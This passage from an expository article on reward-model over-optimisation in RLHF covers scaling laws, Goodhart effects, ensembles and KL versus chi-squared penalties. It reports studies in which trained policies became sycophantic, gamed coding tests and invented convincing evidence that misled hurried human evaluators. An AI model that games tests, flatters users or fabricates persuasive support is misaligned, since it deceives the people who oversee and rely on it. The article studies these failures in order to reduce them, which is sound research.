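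The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. Gao and colleagues make clear in the published version that they chose its form after seeing all the data, although they then fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest. The law also cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ would fix this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

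Neither law has a derivation. Gao and colleagues wrote in an online post about the paper that they suspected the two forms had deeper theoretical reasons. Other researchers have since fitted the reinforcement learning law to methods without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) and proposed a different law that includes the amount of training data (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026).

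The proxy score was harder to describe than the gold score. It rose roughly in a straight line with $d$, but a straight line did not fit well enough, and the team's fits systematically underestimated it at large distances. This makes the laws harder to use in practice, because the proxy score is the one developers can see in ordinary training. To fit $a$ and $b$, they would also need the gold score, which they do not have. Developers could use the laws to plan human evaluations, but would still need to run those evaluations.

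### Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-*n*

At the same divergence, the two methods produce quite different policies. Reinforcement learning needed many more nats than best-of-*n*, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Best-of-*n* chooses among the original model's answers and never makes any of them more than $n$ times as likely. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at every step, building on the changes from the previous steps.

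OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 draws to get that far, but the same number of nats does not mean the two policies are equally optimised, because the methods use them so differently.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between the two scores, but it eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-*n*. The proxy score is arguably the more natural measure of the amount of optimisation, since both methods are designed to raise it.

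### Larger reward models and more data

The team varied the size of the proxy while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed, so the team could use one value of $a$ for every proxy and describe the effect of size with $b$ alone, which fell as the proxies grew.

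Because $b$ appears in an exponent, reducing it modestly can move the peak a long way. In the invented reinforcement learning example, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.79 to 3.09. Because the trends were smooth, the team could also predict the peak score for a proxy of a given size, at least within the range they studied.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Larger models did not need substantially less data to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this, so the finding may be specific to their set-up.

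They also checked whether the small datasets had given the reward models too few training steps. A reward model that always guesses 50 per cent has a loss of 0.693, and lower is better. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same comparisons brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which took as many steps as the four passes, brought it to 0.655. The repeated passes made no difference to the gold score after optimisation, but the additional comparisons improved it substantially, so the reward models had lacked data rather than training steps.

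A developer might be able to judge a reward model's robustness from its loss on held-out comparisons. The team suspected that two reward models with the same loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data, and found some weak evidence for this at $n=1{,}000$. That is only about 6 nats from the initial policy, so we can infer little from it about a policy that reinforcement learning has moved much further.

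### Larger policies

Making the policy larger had little effect on when over-optimisation set in, though one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, first against a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters and then against one with 3 billion. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

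The paper offers one possible explanation, which treats RLHF as a form of Bayesian inference. The initial policy is then a prior, a starting distribution over answers, and the reward shifts probability within it. A larger policy may just model the human demonstrations better, and so be a better prior, without being optimised any harder towards answers that the proxy overrates.

It would be reassuring if larger policies never over-optimised more, but two sizes are very few for finding a trend.

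### The KL penalty as early stopping

Ouyang and colleagues had used a KL penalty to reduce over-optimisation, and Stiennon and colleagues had varied its weight to produce their curve. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several weights, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Their most practically relevant finding was that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial policy, whatever the weight. A run without a penalty moved further than one with a penalty, but had the same gold score when it passed the distance at which the penalised run settled.

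In these experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping, the practice of ending training before the results get worse. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

If this holds more widely, a developer who adds a KL penalty still has to know how far to optimise. A penalty that is too weak lets the policy go past the peak, and one that is too strong gives up real improvement, just as stopping training too late or too early would.

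Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, most of which they had left at their defaults. PPO limits how much the policy changes at each step, even without a penalty on its distance from the initial policy. Like the penalty, this limit slows the growth of the divergence, but it seemed to cause less over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues say they do not know why.

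### Why random error cannot explain the decline

Regressional Goodhart, the selection of answers whose errors happen to raise their proxy score, cannot make the gold score fall. If the gold score and the error are independent and normally distributed, the formula given earlier implies that a fixed fraction of every gain in proxy score is real.

Suppose that both averages are zero, that the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that the errors have one of 0.5. The variances are then 1 and 0.25, and the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1.6, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 3.2. The shortfall has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, but the answers are still getting better. Even if the error had nine times the variance of the gold score, every extra point of proxy score would bring a tenth of a point of real improvement.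 (The same formula holds approximately if the error is not normal but stays within narrow limits.)

The measured gold scores did turn downwards, so either the errors had a different distribution or something else was going on.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors in the proxy reward, whose probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward while its answers are on average no better than before.

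For example, suppose that one in a million of the original policy's answers gets a proxy score of 1,000 by mistake. A new policy that gives such answers one time in 200 raises the average proxy score by 5 points. The other 199 answers are unchanged, so true quality barely moves. The new policy's KL divergence from the original is only 0.04 nats, so even a strong KL penalty would hardly discourage it.

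Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text written by a language model, but were ambiguous on random sequences of tokens. The smaller model's scores on random sequences looked normal. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for sequences with extremely high scores. They calculated that a policy that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would move more than 13 nats from the original model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These reward models therefore seem to have light tails, which suggests but does not prove that their errors do too.

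The remaining assumption is independence, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. It certainly fails in extremal Goodhart, where the size of the error depends on how unusual the answer is. In their 2022 preprint, Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible for the $b$ term, and so for the decline in the gold score. They took the fall in $b$ among larger proxies as a sign that these models handled unfamiliar answers better. They linked regressional Goodhart to $a$, since it makes the gold score rise less steeply than the proxy score from the start.

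This seems plausible and fits the earlier summaries at 250 nats, but the experiments do not test it directly, because they did not separate errors on familiar answers from errors on unfamiliar ones. The 2023 published version omits the passage on extremal Goodhart and says only that the noise must violate the assumptions or that other kinds of Goodhart must be involved. A reader of the online post objected that the effects need not separate so neatly. One of the authors replied that some regressional error could be cleanly separated but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

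### Retraining the reward model

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, developers can stop optimising before the true score peaks, collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, train a fresh reward model on them and then resume. Stiennon and colleagues had done something similar when they added summaries from optimised policies to their data. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate how much this retraining should help.

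They made two simplifying assumptions. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, and the distances $d$ covered in the rounds add up. If a total distance $d$ is divided into $k$ equal rounds, each round adds $\frac{d}{k}\big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$ to the gold score. Multiplying by $k$ gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

The benefit over a single round is $b\,d\log k$. In the invented example with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, a single round to the peak at $d=4.5$ gives a gold score of 1.8. Covering the same distance in two rounds gives 3.0, and in four rounds 4.3. Doubling the number of rounds adds the same amount each time, but it also doubles the number of new reward models needed and, if the datasets stay the same size, the number of comparisons.

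Retraining does not affect the $a$ term in this calculation, so Gao and colleagues predict that it will reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. This makes sense if each new reward model has new random errors, because the policy can then benefit again from errors that happen to raise its score.

The estimate is surely too optimistic for large $k$. If the coefficients stayed the same, developers could run every round up to its own peak, and ten rounds would bring ten times the improvement of one. In the example, this would be a gold score of about 18, or 18 standard deviations above the initial policy's average. Just as absurdly, the predicted score grows without limit when a fixed distance is divided into ever smaller rounds. This happens because the law has an infinite slope at the starting point, where Gao and colleagues already doubted that it held. They say that the estimate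 can only be valid up to some maximum number of rounds, which they leave for others to find.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round, but for most of the methods they compared, the gains diminished after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

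## Later tests: other training methods, more data and several reward models

Gao and colleagues measured their curves with one family of models, one gold reward model and two ways of optimising. Later researchers dropped the separate reward model, added data or combined several reward models. The rise and fall reappeared in most of these tests, although some changes delayed the fall considerably and a few runs never reached it.

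### Direct methods

Direct methods such as DPO can also over-optimise, although they have no separate reward model and the policy writes no new answers during training for such a model to misjudge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by a team that included two of DPO's inventors, reports the familiar over-optimisation curve for these methods.

They compared DPO with two relatives called IPO and SLiC. All three methods start from the margin by which the policy's implicit reward for the preferred answer exceeds that for the rejected one:

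$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

They differ in the function of the margin that training minimises:

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(m)\qquad \text{IPO: } (m-1)^2\qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-m)$$

DPO's loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows, so training always favours a larger margin. SLiC's loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, and IPO's loss rises again beyond 1.

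The team trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of β for each method and size, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the policy's win rate rose with the KL divergence, peaked and then fell. The smallest models declined almost at once. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and its largest model showed little or none. The pattern also appeared when the team applied DPO and SLiC to a different model, Gemma 2, and to comparisons of chat answers.

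The decline can begin very early. When β was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies wrote their best summaries a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, after about 23,000 comparisons. They got worse over the rest of the pass, while the KL divergence kept growing.

Ordinary training statistics did not predict this. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in picking the preferred answer had little or no relationship to the quality of the policy's summaries. The IPO models showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

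The team also fitted the 2022 law for reinforcement learning, $d(a-b\log d)$, to the win rates, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the form of the 2022 law for best-of-*n*, fitted about as well. The results therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but not which formula describes it. Each evaluation used only 256 posts, so a single win rate has a standard error of up to three percentage points, which makes similar curves hard to tell apart.

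DPO is known to exaggerate a preference for length, so longer summaries were an obvious possible cause. The team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model again with a correction for length in its objective. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the over-optimisation remained and may have got worse, so the policies must also have been exploiting features other than length.

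### Answers that appear in no comparison

A policy trained with DPO can drift towards bad answers even if no reward model gives them a high score, because DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, and these are a tiny fraction of what the policy could write.

In the earlier example, the reference policy answers "Tea" one time in five, "Coffee" nearly all the rest of the time, and a twelve-paragraph essay one time in ten thousand. If the dataset has two comparisons, one from a labeller who chose tea over coffee and one from a labeller who chose coffee over tea, DPO's loss is lowest when tea and coffee keep their original odds of one to four. The reference policy meets this condition, but so does a policy that writes the essay 99.9 per cent of the time and splits the remainder one to four between the drinks. The second policy has the same loss even though it has moved about nine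 nats from the reference policy.

The difference would affect PPO, because PPO samples answers from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to them. DPO has no separate term that measures the penalty on new answers. Its derivation assumes that the comparisons determine the reward of every answer, which is not true of any real dataset.

The team proved more generally that, under conditions that conflicting comparisons can satisfy, the losses of direct methods have infinitely many lowest points, including some where the model gives probability to answers outside the data. They also tested a small network on a decision tree with three choices at every step. After training on three demonstrations and one comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths absent from this data. Repeated runs of DPO reached different solutions, as expected if many are equally good.

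With language models, DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely, which moves probability to other answers. This need not be harmful. In the experiments with Reddit summaries, quality at first improved as the preferred summaries became less likely, and declined only after their probability had fallen further.

### More comparisons

More data should make a reward model reliable over a wider range of answers. Gao and colleagues saw this effect but could not find a formula for it as clean as the one for the reward model's size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

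Their theory concerns a policy that can use $M$ comparisons and move $K$ nats from its starting point. It assumes that gold rewards are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of all the answers in the world is relevant to any given prompt. The average improvement $\Delta$ in gold reward then satisfies

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

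The formula combines two limits. The first is that a policy that moves only $K$ nats cannot raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no improvement on average. At best, the policy can choose the highest-quality answer among those $2pM$. If quality is normally distributed, that answer is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean.

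The data limit on $K$ grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so adding data raises it very slowly. Once $K$ has reached the limit, each additional nat of optimisation can help only if the number of comparisons grows by a factor of about 2.7. If every answer were relevant to every prompt ($p=1$), 600 comparisons would allow an improvement of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 would allow at most 5.2, so 500 times as much data would raise the ceiling by 37 per cent. Doubling the ceiling for 600 comparisons would require about a trillion comparisons.

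To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chat conversations, had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to obtain 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers, and they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-*n* reached with each proxy.

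For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak reward. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80 per cent and a straight line in $M$ explained 57 per cent, so the improvement clearly slows as data grow. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from the result for $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$.

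When the team drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a third of them, the formula explained about 95 or 96 per cent of the variation. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted slightly better than the formula. The team suspects that more data is needed with noisy labels before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

A developer with 50,000 comparisons could not use the formula to calculate a safe number of nats, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset and the team had to fit the constants $a$ and $b$ separately in every setting. Even in theory, the improvement the team can guarantee is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of up to about 1.4 for large datasets, and the guarantee holds only for well-chosen comparisons.

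The formula also predicts a different shape from the 2022 laws. Both start with an improvement proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, but the 2022 laws then predict a fall, while the 2026 formula levels off once $K$ exceeds the data limit. The two are compatible because the 2026 formula describes the best that any policy could achieve with the data. The MIT researchers' proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. If the data contain no information about an answer, it gets the average score. Optimising this proxy cannot lower the expected gold reward, which is why the formula predicts a plateau.

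Real reward models can overrate unfamiliar answers, which would explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The 2026 fits use only the peak for each proxy, so they cannot show how steep that fall is. They also extend to only 8 nats for best-of-*n*. The team's other method reweighted the same 8,192 answers with the exact solution of the penalised objective, so no experiment used a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

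### Several reward models

A reward model that scored unfamiliar answers cautiously would come closer to the ideal proxy. One way to build something like it is to train several reward models and distrust the answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order in which they saw the data. The team combined the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of such an *ensemble* in three ways:

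$$\text{average: } \bar r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i\qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i\qquad \text{uncertainty penalty: } \bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The invented scores below use $\lambda=0.5$ and show how the methods differ. People want the answer "Tea", but some or all of the reward models overrate the essay.

| Answer | Scores of the five models | Average | Worst case | Uncertainty penalty |
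|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tea" | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Essay, if the models disagree | −1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Essay, if all make the same error | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

If the models disagree about the essay, averaging still ranks it above "Tea", while the other two methods rank it below. If all five models make the same error, none of the three methods helps.

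Coste and colleagues followed the 2022 experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Best-of-*n* with an ensemble of 44-million-parameter models reached a final gold score about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and 70 to 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. Worst-case scoring and the uncertainty penalty showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats, but plain averaging did over-optimise with noisy labels.

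With PPO, worst-case scoring and the uncertainty penalty reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 and lost much of the improvement. The ensemble seems to have moved the peak far enough out that a small KL penalty could keep the policy from passing it.

The reward models' disagreement during training helps explain the difference between the methods. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when PPO optimised their average, so the policy was finding answers that some of the models overrated. With the uncertainty penalty, the variance grew by only about 20 per cent. In these experiments, four reward models worked noticeably better than three, but adding a fifth helped little.

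### Errors that every reward model shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion with real human preferences. They tested whether the reward models in an ensemble differ enough to offset one another's errors. Reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model, so the team pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times for every task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

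The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they picked the better Reddit summary 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The comparisons had not determined how the models would score the unusual answers that optimisation selects. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, so they were also more likely to overrate the same answers.

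Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so one reward model may score every answer to that prompt ten points higher than another does. The lowest or middle score of several such models is then meaningless. The team solved this by adding a small penalty that keeps the two rewards in each training pair centred on zero.

The results were judged with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. For summaries chosen by best-of-*n*, single reward models gave an average win rate of 85.3 per cent over the initial policy. Averaging the scores of five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging the scores of models from five different pretraining runs raised it to 90 per cent.

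Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. The team trained policies with several different KL penalty weights, and the larger reward model's scores often fell as the penalty weakened. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles from different pretraining runs, where it occurred only at the smallest size. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on the human comparisons, showed more over-optimisation than evaluation with the larger reward model. An evaluator trained on the same data as the proxy can evidently share some of the proxy's errors.

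Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific patterns that ensembles had failed to prevent. In the data for a chat assistant, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training with the ensemble, roughly 50 per cent of the assistant's answers were lists, and the share was similar with three of the five individual reward models. Since lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, labellers do not seem to have favoured them overall. The reward models must have come to score lists higher in some other way, and most of them did so independently.

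In the summarisation task, training doubled the length of the longest sequence of characters shared by a summary and its post. Here the human data did contain a slight preference for copying, which training greatly exaggerated. When the team instead rewarded factual consistency with a news article, the policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims can contain fewer errors, and every reward model in the ensemble rewarded this strategy.

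A short calculation shows why more reward models cannot solve the problem. Suppose each model's error has variance $v$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average of $k$ models then has variance

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error by 40 per cent, and averaging a million reduces it by 50 per cent. The remaining half comes from error the models share. An uncertainty penalty does not detect this error either, because the penalty depends only on how much the models disagree. The problem is likely to grow as the policy changes, since ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty about inputs far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

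Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three final layers, each producing its own score. PPO with an ordinary reward model showed the familiar rise and fall, while the version with three layers declined less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several other designs, including ensembles that add small trainable components to one network and a method that averages the reward models' parameters instead of their scores. These designs save computation by sharing a pretrained network, but the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models built from the same pretrained network also share more errors.

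Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested averaged ensembles on newer language models. These are their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO with one reward model | PPO with an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
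| Average answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 |
| Coding answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% |

The ensemble prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy and less than a third of the increase in gaming. It also reduced the policy's helpfulness score in the sycophancy experiment from 79.2 to 66.9. The team used the ensemble as a baseline for their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than a developer who relied on it would. The result still agrees with what Eisenstein and colleagues found with much older models.

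### Rare, enormous errors

An ensemble changes the reward, while a developer could also change the penalty. According to the theory of Kwa and colleagues, the KL penalty works only if extremely large errors are rare enough. The inequality behind the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ limit shows why. For a policy that has moved $K$ nats, the average error $\varepsilon$ in the reward of its answers satisfies, for every positive $t$,

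$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]\;\le\;\frac{K+\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t\varepsilon}\big]}{t}$$

If the error is light-tailed, the expectation on the right is finite for some $t$, and the number of nats limits how much error the policy can exploit. If the error is heavy-tailed, $e^{t\varepsilon}$ can grow faster than the probability of a large error shrinks. The expectation is then infinite for every $t$, and the inequality sets no limit.

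The earlier example of one answer in a million that gets 1,000 points by mistake comes close to this. At β = 50, the KL penalty is so strong that a one-point advantage raises an answer's odds relative to another by only 2 per cent, so training would hardly improve the policy. Yet the exact solution multiplies the odds of the mis-scored answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the policy gives it 99.8 per cent of the time.

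Chi-squared divergence makes such changes far more expensive:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1$$

An answer that becomes $w$ times as likely contributes its new probability times $\log w$ to the KL divergence, and its new probability times $w$ to the chi-squared divergence. Raising the probability of the mistaken answer from one in a million to one in 200 therefore adds only 0.04 nats to the KL divergence but 25 to the chi-squared divergence. For small changes to a policy, the two measures differ by only a factor of about two.

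Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty of weight β also changes the exact solution. As long as no probability would become negative, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(1+\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r(x)}{2\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward under the reference policy. An answer's probability now grows in a straight line with its reward and no longer exponentially. At β = 50, the mistaken answer becomes only eleven times as likely, or eleven in a million. More generally, the average error can rise by at most the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy, multiplied by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This limit holds even for heavy-tailed errors, provided that their variance is finite.

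The drawback of this protection is that the chi-squared penalty restricts rare excellent answers in the same way as rare mistakes, so the policy stays close to answers it already gives fairly often. The penalty also doesn't prevent bias amplification. In the original example with only tea and coffee, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 would make the policy answer "Tea" every time, slightly more often than with the KL penalty.

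Developers may not need this protection yet, since the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. But they point out that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, and that future sources of reward may have them too. For example, a program that awards points without an upper limit could contain a bug that awards a million.

### AI judges and written scoring rubrics

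Developers often give an AI judge a *rubric*, a written list of criteria to check. Wang and colleagues count rubric grading among the evaluation methods that policies can exploit, and point out that any evaluator gives the same score to many different answers.

In the exact solution, training multiplies the probabilities of answers with equal scores by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. Suppose that, on hard questions, a policy gives an honest partial answer 90 per cent of the time, a sound and complete answer 1 per cent of the time, and a complete-looking fabrication 9 per cent of the time. The partial answer scores 6 out of 10, which matches its true quality. The other two satisfy every item in the rubric and score 10, although the fabrication is worthless. After training at β = 0.5, fabrications are still nine times as common as sound answers and make up about 90 per cent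 of all answers. The average score rises from 6.4 to 10, while the average true quality falls from 5.5 to 1.

Adding a rubric item against fabrication would fix this if the judge could apply it reliably. A rubric is at least easier to correct than a learned reward model, for which a developer has to collect new comparisons. But the developer first has to notice the fault, and using another AI judge may not reveal it.

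Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers of their trained Llama policies with those of the initial policy. It preferred the PPO policy's answers 62.3 per cent of the time in the sycophancy experiment and 56.8 per cent in the coding experiment, even though sycophancy had doubled and more than half of the coding answers gamed the tests. Some of this preference may have been justified, because the helpfulness score had risen from 44.8 to 79.2 and the share of coding problems solved on held-out tests from 31.6 to 37.1 per cent. But a developer who looked only at GPT-4o's judgements would have concluded that both policies had improved, and training on those judgements would probably not have removed the sycophancy or the test-gaming.

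## When the human judge is misled

People can also prefer wrong answers, just as the robot's evaluators approved when its hand only appeared to grasp the object. A reward model trained on such choices may predict approval very well, and a policy trained against it will learn whatever wins approval, correct or not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing how often answers were correct with how often people with limited time believed them.

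### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues needed tasks on which they could establish the truth without relying on hurried evaluators. For question answering they used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five readers without a time limit had settled the correct answer. For programming they used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. A program was correct only if it passed every unit test for its problem, 34 on average. (A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output.)

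The team used PPO to train policies with about 7 billion parameters. For question answering, it tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's ratings of answers with arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people. Actual correctness predicted human judgements less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

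Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers about passages. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, and reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and the team had screened out careless applicants.

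Evaluators approved an answer if they were more than 50 per cent confident in it. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. The team calculated it on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
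| Change in correctness | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators chose between the two answers less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the policy, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code (558 seconds against 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

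The false-positive rates come from a fairly small sample, about 100 of the 250 questions per task on which evaluators judged both policies. With one judgement per answer, each rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The error rate also rose for 71 and 76 per cent of evaluators in the two question-answering experiments and for nine of the ten programmers. But with so few programmers, the statistical evidence for the programmers' increase is weak ($p=0.049$).

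In a control experiment, the team rewarded the policy only for correct answers or for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. For programming, this suggests that the imperfect reward caused the misleading behaviour. The question-answering result is harder to interpret, because the policy was not rewarded for writing good arguments. Its explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators marked themselves as unsure, which counted as not approving the answer.

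### How the wrong answers became convincing

Even before training, the policy invented evidence for wrong answers, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer. In one case the policy produced quotations full of precise economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The policy also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer, so checking them against the text did not expose the mistake. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed.

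Training changed the programs in ways that made the evaluators' usual checks less effective. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained policy wrote less of it. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on tests. These programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the initial policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

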